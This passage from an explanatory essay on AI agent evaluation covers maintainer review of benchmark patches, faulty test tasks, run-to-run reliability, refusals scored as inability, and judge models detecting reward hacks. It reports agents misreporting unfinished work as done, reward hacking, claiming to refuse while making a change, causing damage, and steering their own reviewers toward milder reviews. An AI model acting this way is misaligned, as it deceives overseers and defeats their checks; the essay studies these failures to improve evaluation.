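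METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and these four reviewed 296 patches written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches. The rest were a sample of failures, which METR used to check whether the tests often rejected good work. METR did not tell the reviewers whether a person or a model had written a patch. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

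Reviewers are not perfectly consistent either. When METR had maintainers review 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. On average, acceptance was 35 percentage points below the test pass rate before this adjustment and about 24 points below it afterward. These gaps imply that a little under 60% of all attempts passed the tests, while the maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or about a third after the adjustment.

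The adjustment could be too small, because reviewers may have recognised some of the human patches. If so, 68% overstates how often they would accept equally good work from a stranger. But METR found nearly the same gap when it used a more lenient criterion, counting a patch as a success if the reviewer thought it was more than 80% of the way to acceptance. About 85% of the human patches met roughly that standard.

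Some rejected patches didn't fix the reported bug, some broke other code, and some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did notably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may differ for current ones. But the study does show that a 60% score on this benchmark did not mean an agent could resolve 60% of a project's bug reports unaided.

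### Faults in the test

A flawed test can make the score too high or too low. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* (ddkang) gives an example from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. An agent was asked how long a route would take and answered "45 + 8 minutes". The benchmark marked this correct, although the right answer was 63 minutes. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that many agent benchmarks have problems in their tasks or scoring.

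Tests of code can also reject good solutions. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may fail a different but valid fix, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*. Agents lose marks for other reasons unrelated to the skill being tested, including refusals, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists among the quality issues in its runs. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results, overly strict limits on numerical answers made the benchmark underestimate Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

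Broken software is another common cause of failure. In Kapoor and colleagues' CORE-Bench runs, agents met an obstacle they could not get past, such as a package that would not install, in 40% of failed runs and 11% of successful ones. The gap was wider on AssistantBench, at 56% and 2%, but the judge there flagged only runs that had ended without a final answer, and those were very unlikely to succeed anyway.

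Kirgis and colleagues' review of τ-Bench Airline, the fullest study of a faulty test, found faults in half of the 50 tasks. They started with the results of 13 models and looked for tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and on which more capable agents did relatively worse. The second pattern suggests a faulty task because a capable agent that follows the policy will fail if the answer key violates it. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged failed runs alongside the policy and the answer key, and the team then checked each task by hand. Nine tasks had answers that contradicted the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one of these last eight, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

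Average pass^5 was 20.8% with the faulty tasks and 40.0% without them. If the 20.8% covers all 50 tasks, half of them faulty, it is the midpoint between the averages for the sound and faulty tasks. The faulty tasks would then have averaged 2 × 20.8% − 40.0% = 1.6%, meaning the agents almost never solved them reliably.

This is to be expected of tasks that an agent can't pass by doing the right thing, but it is also partly a result of the search, which started with tasks that nearly everyone failed. Removing such tasks raises the average even if they aren't faulty. The manual checks offer some protection against this, as does an independent list by a team at Amazon, which flagged 24 tasks, 20 of them also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. However, the judges were instructed to skip any run that the benchmark had passed. They could therefore find tasks that failed good work but not tasks that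 passed bad work, so 40.0% may be too high.

Even a sound pass/fail test leaves out how an agent fails. In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues had a judge find the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

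An improper refund and a wrongly entered baggage count can both fail a task, so two agents can get the same score while making very different mistakes. An airline would care a lot about the difference, since customers would soon learn which agent gives in to requests for improper refunds. It is clearer that a gap exists than how large the ratio is, because the ratio comes from only 13 tasks and Kirgis and colleagues do not report checking this judge against human readers.

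### What a second run would have shown

A score from one run also says nothing about whether the agent would do the same again. Pass^5 estimates this for five runs, and the same method works for any number k. With T tasks, cᵢ successes in nᵢ runs of task i, and C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the formula is:

pass^k = (1/T) × Σ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k)

For example, if an agent solves a task in four of five runs, its estimated chance of solving it twice in a row is C(4, 2) / C(5, 2) = 6/10. Its estimated chance of solving it five times in a row is 0. This table compares two invented agents that each attempted three tasks, with five runs per task.

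| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on the three tasks | 5, 4 and 1 | 5, 5 and 0 |
| Average pass rate | 67% | 67% |
| Share of tasks solved at least once | 100% | 67% |
| pass^2 | 53% | 67% |
| pass^5 | 33% | 67% |

Agent A looks better if one success is enough, for instance when a programmer can try several patches and keep the one that works. Agent B looks better if nobody will check the results. Agent B is also easier to manage, because its owner can learn which task not to give it.

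In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured this kind of difference in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of the 26 τ-Bench Airline tasks that the Amazon team had judged sound and at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero. Results still varied from run to run, for reasons such as rounding in parallel computation.

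Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score combines consistency across runs, robustness to faults and rephrased instructions, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. Over 24 months of releases, the score rose moderately on τ-Bench and hardly at all on GAIA, even though accuracy rose a good deal. Newer models got better at estimating their own chances of success but remained inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, but none of the tested models was close to that.

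Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, which they attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 when an agent always succeeds and also when it always fails, so the finding needs some care, because a weak model can score well by failing the hard tasks every time. The measure also tends to be too high when there are few runs per task. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but with five runs per task its expected score is 0.2.

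Harmful actions vary between runs too. In Khurdi's tests, no model caused damage on every run of any task. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of the approval task. If p is the chance of damage in a run, the chance of seeing no damage in k independent runs is (1 − p)^k. For p = 5/32, a single run would show no damage 84% of the time, and a tester would need 18 runs to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5%.

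Across 13 combinations of model and task that sometimes produced damage, a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time on average. For five combinations with models Khurdi had held back for a later test, the figure was 57.5%. Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would be neither very rare nor certain, so these numbers don't measure how often agents do harm in ordinary work.

### The case against reading transcripts

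Kirgis and colleagues conclude that agent evaluations are credible only if a person or program analyses the transcripts. They reply to three objections, and the evidence supports some of the replies better than others.

Most of the known loopholes in CAISI's agent evaluations were fixable, but CAISI learned that it needed the fixes by searching transcripts. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes several simple ones. Coding agents now work offline, security agents can reach only approved sites, and the instructions for CVE-Bench state that crashing the server by other means counts as a failure. This experience supports both the argument that properly built tests would make reading the runs unnecessary and the reply from Kirgis and colleagues that designers cannot foresee every shortcut, particularly as agents become more capable.

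Khurdi's method supports the objection more strongly. Comparing entire databases reveals unauthorised changes without any reading, and more reliably than a judge could. The method is less general, though, because somebody has to specify which changes would be harmful for each task, and a database comparison will not show that an agent copied its answer from a website. A better check can therefore replace reading for some failures, but it is still fair to call reading "necessary" for others.

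Whether an agent's shortcut matters depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. If only outcomes matter, an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues object that a benchmark exists to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, where the shortcut may not be available. This seems right for GPT-5's walkthrough, since nobody publishes walkthroughs for undiscovered vulnerabilities. It is less convincing for GPT-4o's flood of random data, because a real attacker who wanted the server offline would not care how it happened. That run is good evidence that the agent can disable such a server, but no evidence that it can exploit the vulnerability.

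METR's study complicates the objection in another way. The maintainers also judged an outcome, the submitted code, and they didn't need the transcript to see what was wrong with it. The remedy in that case was a fuller judgement of the result, which even someone who cares only about outcomes should want.

Using judges to read transcripts brings back the same problems, because in practice most transcripts are read by language models, which make mistakes of their own. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding a specific behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They add that judging transcripts costs less than running more tests, because each transcript needs only a few readings.

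The team's own figures partly support this reply. On τ-Bench Airline, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty, and the team's manual review confirmed 23 of them (66%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, of which the review confirmed 24 (73%). Half the tasks were faulty, so flagging at random would have been right 50% of the time. But GPT-5 missed only two faulty tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed only one, which makes them useful for a first pass before people check the results.

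People also disagreed about these tasks. Chance-corrected agreement with the team's list (κ) was 0.44 for GPT-5, 0.60 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.64 for the human reviewers at Amazon, so Sonnet 4.5 matched the list almost as closely as a second group of experts did. The comparison somewhat favours the model judges, because the team saw the judges' flags before making its own decisions.

Judges did better on narrower questions. Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of 31 to 49 flagged runs on three benchmarks and confirmed 87% to 100% of the flags. The cases the judge missed matter more for unrecorded failures, but the researchers did not measure how many there were because that would have meant reading long, unflagged transcripts.

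A judge can also miss a failure by relying on the agent's account. In 12 of 16 runs of Khurdi's approval task, Llama 3.3 70B said it was refusing to make the change but made it anyway. Khurdi argues that graders who work from transcripts would count these runs as safe refusals. A judge that relies on the closing message probably would, but one that also reads the agent's commands should detect the contradiction.

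Better information considerably improves the judgments of reviewer models. CAISI's reviewers gave fewer false alarms once they had the intended solution to each task, and they worked best with concrete examples of what to flag and what to ignore. CAISI also combined several reviewers to even out individual errors.

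## How does the wording of the evaluator's question decide what is found?

CAISI got better judgements from its reviewer models by changing what it told them. Wording matters at two points in an evaluation. The question behind the score determines which outcomes count as the same result, and the instructions to a reader determine what in a transcript looks like a finding rather than noise.

### When refusal counts as inability, and inability as safety

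Suppose that an evaluator sends 100 requests for working malware to each of two models and scores the answers twice, once for capability and once for safety, with these invented results:

| What happened | Cautious model | Weak model | Capability test: does the malware work? | Safety test: is the answer harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 60 | 0 | Fail | Safe |
| Tried but could not do it | 10 | 70 | Fail | Safe |
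| Did it badly (malware that does not run) | 20 | 20 | Fail | Harmful |
| Did harm (working malware) | 10 | 10 | Pass | Harmful |

Both models score 10% on the capability test and 70% on the safety test. Someone who had both scores couldn't tell the models apart, because both tests group refusals with failed attempts. The capability test counts the cautious model's 60 refusals as inability. The safety test counts 70 of the weak model's answers as safe, although the weak model tried to comply every time.

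The chance that a model produces working malware is the chance that it tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds when it tries. The cautious model tries 40% of the time and succeeds in 25% of its attempts, while the weak model always tries and succeeds 10% of the time. Both models therefore produce working malware 10% of the time, but the two factors change for different reasons. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model past its refusals, could raise the cautious model's rate to 25% if the refused requests are no harder than the others. It would not change the weak model's rate, because that model already tries every time. An upgrade that let both models succeed in 90% of their attempts would raise the cautious model's rate to 36% and the weak model's to 90%.

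The UK AI Security Institute ran into the first half of this problem in its hacking study. One model, called B4, did not engage with the puzzle in at least 30% of its 710 attempts. The analysts noticed because about 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed this apology into the tool for submitting answers, which only checked whether a string solved the puzzle. It called that tool about 60,000 times, an average of about 85 times per attempt. The Institute concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the puzzles it had not attempted.

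The effect of refusals on a score depends on how the evaluators calculate it. The study's headline figure was the share of puzzles that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. If a model refused 30% of its attempts at random, it would refuse all ten attempts at a given puzzle about six times in a million, so refusals would lower this figure only by reducing the number of real attempts. But refusals that cluster on particular puzzles can remove those puzzles from the score. Refusals lower an average pass rate whether they are random or clustered.

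Even the number of refusals found depends on the wording of the search. For another model, B5, 10% of transcripts contained a stock apology, while 31% contained a warning about the developer's usage policy. An analyst who searched only for the apology would have found about a third as many affected runs as one who searched for the warning, though the warning did not necessarily end the run.

Some models never refused outright but, after a first attempt, declared the puzzle impossible, told the user what to do next, or said goodbye, and then stopped using their tools. The Institute calls these "soft refusals", but the text alone does not show whether the model was unwilling or had run out of ideas. A language model scanned the messages from ten puzzles that no model solved and found such statements in 20% to 60% of the messages from three of the models. The scanner read one message at a time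 and chose from a fixed list of labels, which the Institute assumed were accurate. The Institute also suspected that better standing instructions would have kept some of these models working. If so, the scaffold caused part of the recorded inability.

The opposite error, mistaking inability for safety, is a particular risk when the request is hard to make out. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that accept text, images, video and sound. A harmful request might reach a model as a noisy recording paired with a picture. A model that can't understand the recording will probably say something harmless, so it would look safe if evaluators only counted harmful answers.

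The benchmark therefore attaches three yes-or-no labels to each answer: whether the model understood the input, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the model refused. To check understanding, the evaluators separately ask the model to describe what it sees or hears. The harm rate then covers only the inputs that the model understood:

harm rate = (answers that were harmful, to inputs the model understood) / (inputs the model understood)

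For the open model MiniCPM-o 2.6, this rate averaged 18% for inputs of a single type and 60% for inputs that combined sound, pictures and text. If the model had understood only half of the combined inputs (a hypothetical share) and answered the rest harmlessly, a simple count across all combined inputs would have given 30%.

The simple count is still the right measure of how much harm the present model does. The conditional rate is a better guide to what will happen once a new version understands more, but it leaves out harmful answers to requests the model misunderstood. The benchmark's overall safety score also depends on a choice about how to score refusals. A model that always refuses gets 1.0, while one that never refuses and never does harm, for instance by always steering the user towards something safe, gets 0.67.

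Labeling these outcomes separately seems quite feasible, at least for single answers. Five language models voted on each label, and people decided the 3–2 splits. On a sample of 500 answers, the models' majority matched that of three human annotators 94% of the time on understanding, 93% on refusal and 90% on harm. Most disagreements about harm concerned borderline severity.

### Reviewers who did not know what to look for

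*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research essay by Ryan Greenblatt, describes how much one model's review of another's work can depend on the question it is asked. Greenblatt mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks, and the models often stopped early and reported success. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running its functions. It wrote the new functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

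The models would usually admit such problems when he asked about them. He had a model build a set of questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but the questions gave away one of the intermediate answers. The model showed him a tidy sample without comment when he asked to see some of the data, but named the flaw at once when he asked whether there were any issues. Another time, a model merged several attempts at a task and summarised them without pointing out that one had got its good results by cheating. It admitted the cheating as soon as he asked.

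Separate reviewer models helped, but they were much more likely to miss cheating without instructions to look for it that specified what kind. Even explicit instructions sometimes failed, because the reviewer found the write-up of the work persuasive. When the working model launched its own reviewer, it sometimes wrote instructions that produced a milder review. Models also sometimes took "please look for issues" as a hint that an issue existed, and one repeatedly asked where the issue was when there was none.

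The essay describes one user's experience with two models that Anthropic has since replaced, and it gives few counts. Greenblatt says his tasks were harder and less supervised than most people's, which probably made the problems more common. He expects other companies' models to behave similarly, but he used them less.

He also writes that Anthropic's system cards had led him to expect better behaviour than he saw. He attributes some of the gap to his unusual use of the models and some to Anthropic fitting its models to its own measurements, and he suspects that commercial incentives or other biases may explain some of the rest. In the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls it the best-aligned model it had released "on essentially every dimension we can measure". According to Greenblatt, the same card reports reward hacking in about 20% of runs on impossible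 tasks despite clear instructions against it, a rate similar to that of earlier models. In peralice's quick experiment, Claude Fable 5.2, a still later model, took shortcuts in about a third of its runs on one test.

These figures measure how often models took shortcuts. Greenblatt's main complaint was that the models made poor work look finished and didn't mention what they had skipped. A rate of reward hacking can't confirm or refute that. To test it, an evaluator has to ask whether the final message tells the user about any shortcut the model took.

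### Judges tested on known cheating

To measure how well a judge finds cheating, researchers need transcripts in which they already know where the cheating is. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, assembled 517 coding transcripts, 268 of which contained a reward hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them on instruction, and three software engineers checked them. The six models that acted as judges were told to look for reward hacking but were not shown the list of 54 kinds of hack on which the transcripts were based. They read the transcripts either one at a time or in groups of five or ten, where they looked for the odd ones out.

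The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single transcripts and 63% when it could compare them. The paper calls this score a "Detection Rate" and sometimes describes it as the share of hacks found, but it is actually a macro F1. F1 combines precision P, the share of the judge's flags that are right, with sensitivity R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 score for hacked transcripts and the F1 score for clean ones. On the full set, a judge that labeled every transcript clean would score about 33%, so 45% is a poor result. A judge that never flagged a clean transcript would score 45% by catching only one hack in eight, and 63% by catching about one in three. If GPT-5.2 flagged some clean transcripts, it must have caught a larger share of hacks than these estimates. The one-in-three estimate is rougher because the mix of hacked and clean transcripts varied between groups.

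Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same effect more strongly. When it judged transcripts one at a time, every transcript it flagged did contain a hack, but it missed most of the hacks. When it judged them in groups of ten, its score rose by 34 percentage points, the largest gain of any model. A shortcut that looks like ordinary sloppiness in a single transcript may stand out when compared with nine others. Part of the gain could also come from the wording of the task, since a model asked to find the odd ones out has reason to expect some.

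When judges compared the transcripts in a group, all of them became better at naming the type of hack as the share of clean transcripts rose from 25% to 90%. Comparison is therefore weaker when a model takes the same shortcut in nearly every run, because the shortcut then looks like the normal way to do the task.

Deshpande and colleagues also read 34 transcripts per judge to see why it had been right or wrong. Judges often excused a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the result, or because the agent had been open about problems such as inefficient code. They also described worthless solutions as engineering flaws rather than reward hacking, even with a more directed prompt. In those cases the judge had identified the fault but classified it differently, which suggests that more precise wording can direct a judge's attention without changing what it counts as reward hacking.

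The judges were much better at identifying some kinds of hack than others. They scored from about 0.6 to 0.95 at naming the type for mechanical hacks, such as tampering with tests, but from 0 to 0.4 for hacks that depend on context, such as using leaked information or misusing tools. Three of the best judges agreed with one another on 91% of cases (κ of 0.81). Since all of them missed many hacks, they must often have missed the same ones, and a second judge with the same instructions would probably have added little.

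The transcripts are artificial, and the model that wrote them was told to make the hacks subtle, so the scores are weak evidence of how well judges do on ordinary runs. The difference between reading a transcript on its own and comparing it with others is more likely to hold there too.

### What people miss while looking for something else

Studies of people offer a clearer comparison between narrow and broad instructions, because psychologists have long studied *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something visible while attending to another task. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer, in chest scans. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not see it, although eye tracking showed that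 most of those 20 had looked straight at it. In an interview with Spiegel (2013), Drew concluded that what we tell professional searchers to look for partly determines what they see.

Radiologists never need to find a gorilla in a scan, so it is an unfair test. In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) used a real tumour instead. They told 50 radiologists to mark every lung nodule of at least 3 mm. The final scan also showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across, about 30 times the minimum nodule size. Directly after that scan, the researchers asked whether it had shown either abnormality. 33 of the 50 radiologists (66%) said it had shown no signs of breast cancer, and 15 (30%) said it had shown no swollen lymph nodes.

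Another 30 radiologists saw the same scan with a different question. They had to tick the abnormalities present on a list that included lung nodules, a breast mass, swollen lymph nodes and pneumonia. Only one (3%) missed the mass, and three (10%) missed the lymph nodes.

The researchers did not assign radiologists to the two groups at random, and the second group worked online and saw only two scans. These other differences are unlikely to explain a fall from 66% to 3%. But the list named the breast mass, so the study shows how much it helps to name a fault, not whether an open question such as "is anything wrong here?" would have helped as much.

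Expertise did not help the radiologists see the mass, since those who missed it had about as much experience, and found about as many nodules, as those who saw it. Those who missed it still did not report seeing it when asked directly just after the scan. A judge model is better placed to answer a second question because the transcript is still in its input. This may be why Greenblatt's models could name a flaw as soon as he asked.

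Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, reviewed 14 papers on the subject and concluded that most do not clearly demonstrate inattentional blindness. The object has to be entirely unexpected, and radiologists know that a scan may show other diseases. If the radiologists were partly watching for those diseases, Williams and colleagues measured divided attention instead. Their scan also contained two extra abnormalities, and noticing one may have led people to look for the other.

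Why a doctor missed a tumour matters for the remedy, although, as the review acknowledges, it makes no difference to the patient. Attention tests partly predict who divides attention well, so an employer could use them to select careful readers, but they barely predict who notices something unexpected. For that problem, Hults and colleagues suggest an additional review by someone with different expectations or a different task. An evaluation team could similarly give a second reader a different question.

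One experiment in the review comes closer to isolating the effect of the task. Surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation that showed two foreign objects, a swab near the edge of the picture and a suture in the centre. Some counted the movements of the instruments, and the others only watched. Only 8% of those who were counting noticed the swab, compared with 47% of the others, while about 90% of both groups noticed the suture. The narrow task mainly made people less likely to notice the object that lay away from where it directed their eyes.

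### Gorillas in data

The wording of a question can also determine whether anyone looks at the evidence in a way that reveals what is there. For *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students invented data on the daily steps and body mass index of 1,786 people. When plotted against each other, the two measures formed a picture of a waving gorilla. One group of students was asked to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women took different numbers of steps on average, and then to say what else the data showed. The other group was asked only what it concluded from the data.

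Of the 19 students with hypotheses, 14 missed the gorilla, compared with 5 of the 14 without (P = 0.034). Yanai and Lercher write that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to find it, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Students without a hypothesis found it 64% of the time, about two and a half times the 26% rate for students with one.

Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* argues that even this is modest evidence. Its reanalysis compares two claims, that hypotheses make students miss the gorilla more often and that they make no difference. The results were about six times as likely under the first claim, or three times as likely if that claim allowed for an effect in either direction. With the higher figure, someone who initially thought the two claims equally likely should end up about 86% confident in the first.

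Students could answer the specific questions without plotting the data, and many of those with hypotheses never made the plot, so they had no chance to see what it showed. An evaluator who asks only for a pass rate is in a similar position, because they can calculate it without opening a transcript.

Expectations also affect what people conclude from a picture they do look at. Yanai and Lercher (2021) showed students an invented plot of wealth and happiness in which the overall trend was downward but the trend within each age group was upward. Among students who expected a positive relationship, 42 of 119 (35%) concluded that there was one, compared with 7 of 52 (13%) among those who expected a negative one. Both conclusions have some support in the plot, so the students were choosing which pattern to report more than they were missing something.

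*Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the gorilla data, using the open version of the question. Both models reported averages, spreads and correlations, and neither mentioned a gorilla. When the tester uploaded an image of the plot, GPT-4o mentioned an "artistic pattern" and Claude concluded that the data must be artificial, but neither recognised the animal. A month later, *OpenAI vs the gorilla dataset* reported a similar result with OpenAI's data-analysis feature, which ran a significance test and then interpreted a question about the gorilla figuratively.

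This doesn't show that a narrow question makes a model miss more, because the test had no group that was given hypotheses. The models also seem to have written the code for their plots without receiving the resulting images, so at first they had no picture to examine. But they also had trouble with the uploaded image. *Are LLMs able to notice the “gorilla in the data”?* (2025), a forum discussion of the test, includes several reports that a model given only the image identified a gorilla or a monkey. Some commenters suspected that the earlier talk of statistics had led the model to look for statistics. That would fit the human results, but the evidence is a few anecdotes about models that are now nearly two years old.

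### The cost of a narrow question

Narrow questions remain in use because they work well on their target. In a study that Hults and colleagues cite, doctors doing a routine reading of brain scans found the lesions in 39 of 60 patients (65%). Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in 55.5 of the 60 patients on average (92.5%). Every patient had a lesion, so the study can't show how many false alarms the instructions would have caused.

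These figures allow a rough estimate of when a narrow question is worth asking. Suppose that a narrow question catches 92.5% of the failures it names and 34% of all others, the share of radiologists who saw the breast mass while looking for nodules. Suppose also that an open reading catches 65% of every kind. If s is the share of failures that are of the named kind, the two approaches find the same number when

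0.925s + 0.34(1 − s) = 0.65

This gives s ≈ 0.53, so the narrow question finds more failures overall only if the kind it names makes up more than about half of them. The three rates come from different abnormalities and different readers, so the exact threshold means little. The calculation mainly shows that a question can be excellent for finding the kind of failure it names and still lower the total number found.

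Evaluators can ask several narrow questions instead of one, like the checklist Williams and colleagues gave their second group, but each added question brings its own false alarms. If 20 questions each independently flag 3% of fault-free transcripts, about 46% of those transcripts will receive at least one flag, which someone has to check. A list also covers only the failures its author thought of, so evaluators have to search without a set question to find the rest.

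Nobody knows s in advance, and the existing record is a biased guide to it. Suppose half of all failures are of the named kind. At the rates above, an evaluator who asks the narrow question would record 46% of all failures as the named kind and 17% as something else. Anyone who relied on that record would conclude that the named kind makes up 73% of failures, well above the threshold, and would have good reason to keep asking the same question.

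## How does the choice of tests leave whole kinds of failure untested?

A reader may miss a failure in a transcript because of how a question is worded. But if the tests don't include tasks that trigger the failure, it won't appear in the transcript, and nobody will see it until the model is in use.

### Where test items come from

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 specialists review 445 language-model benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024. About two-thirds of the benchmarks combined several sources. Benchmark creators wrote new items by hand for 43% of them, reused earlier benchmarks for 43%, drew on human exams and other existing material for 38%, and had language models write items for 31%.

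Exams written for people leave out abilities that examiners can take for granted in a human candidate. No medical exam checks whether the candidate can count the fingers in a photograph or will give the same answer when a question is rephrased. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can calculate with larger numbers.

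Reused benchmarks keep the gaps of the originals, and they also become less useful over time. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks. In 29 of them, the leading models' scores had become so close that the benchmark hardly distinguished between the models any more.

Past failures are a better guide to where models go wrong. BIG-Bench Hard, for example, collects 23 tasks on which earlier models did badly. But somebody has to notice a failure before it can become a test item, and the people who complain about chatbots are disproportionately skilled users with hard tasks. A test suite built from complaints would therefore overrepresent the failures those users encounter.

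Red teamers can test for things that have never happened, but only those they think of. They also tend to write requests with an obviously harmful purpose, because they want to see whether the model refuses, whereas a real fraudster has good reason to make the request look routine.

Wherever they get their test items, benchmark creators favour ones that a program can grade. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, and 41% used nothing else. Exact matching can grade a date or a sum, but not a letter of condolence or advice on which of two projects to cancel. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

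### Jobs and risks with few tests or none

The preference for easy grading has shaped the tests for agents. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) gathered 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. They sampled 10,288 and used GPT-5 to match each one with jobs and skills in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. Computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US jobs, had by far the most tasks. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although the researchers classify 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital.

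Wang and colleagues attribute this mostly to convenience, since programming tasks are easy to state and check. They accept that programming skill can help in many other fields, but a test of software repairs won't show whether an agent misreads a contract.

Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't broaden coverage much. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks but covers 13% of the fields of work in the database, while GDPval covers 48% with only 220 tasks. These figures overstate coverage, because a field counts as covered if a single task matches it.

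*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) did a similar count for risks. The European Union's AI Act has special requirements for general-purpose models that could cause severe, large-scale harm, and its Code of Practice lists 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies for developers to consider. Prandi and colleagues had a Gemini model label each of the 194,955 questions in six public benchmarks with every capability and tendency on the list that it tested.

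| Capability or tendency | Questions |
|---|---|
| Stating falsehoods as fact (hallucination) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Processing images, sound and other media | 9,502 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Seeking power or resisting changes to its goals | 15 |
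| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

The large numbers overstate the coverage. Most of the questions labelled as testing hallucination come from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. They are ordinary factual questions, given that label because a wrong answer would be a falsehood. The MMLU count also appears to include about 100,000 practice questions supplied for training, while the test itself has about 14,000. Most of the questions under "images, sound and other media" only describe a picture in words. One benchmark, BBQ, supplies 96% of the questions on bias.

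The small numbers depend on which six benchmarks the researchers chose. Their survey found that both OpenAI and Anthropic used biosecurity tests from SecureBio, but those tests are not among the six. Prandi and colleagues also leave out confidential testing by groups such as METR and Apollo Research, arguing that the public cannot use it to hold a developer to account. The zeros therefore describe only a set of popular public benchmarks, and somebody may well be testing for those risks elsewhere.

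The zeros may also be undercounts. The Gemini model agreed well with human experts on 597 questions (κ of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies), but a sample of that size would contain few or no examples of categories this rare. The agreement therefore doesn't show that the model would have recognised a question about evading oversight.

### Measuring coverage from inside a model

Both of these counts start from a list that people wrote, so they miss any gap that isn't on it. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, start from the model instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Another language model gives each feature a short label based on texts that strongly activate it, and the paper calls these labelled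 features "concepts".

The coverage score for a concept takes three steps:

1. For each test item, add up how strongly the concept is active on every token and divide by the number of tokens. Long items then count no more than short ones.
2. Add up these averages over all the items in a benchmark, and divide the total by the mean total for all concepts. A score of 1 means that the benchmark exercises this concept as much as its average concept.
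3. Average the scores over all the benchmarks in the suite, counting 0 wherever the concept never becomes active.

This invented example has two benchmarks and only four concepts. The mean total is 2 in benchmark A and 10 in benchmark B.

| Concept | Total in A | Score in A | Total in B | Score in B | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 6 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Football | 2 | 1 | 20 | 2 | 1.5 |
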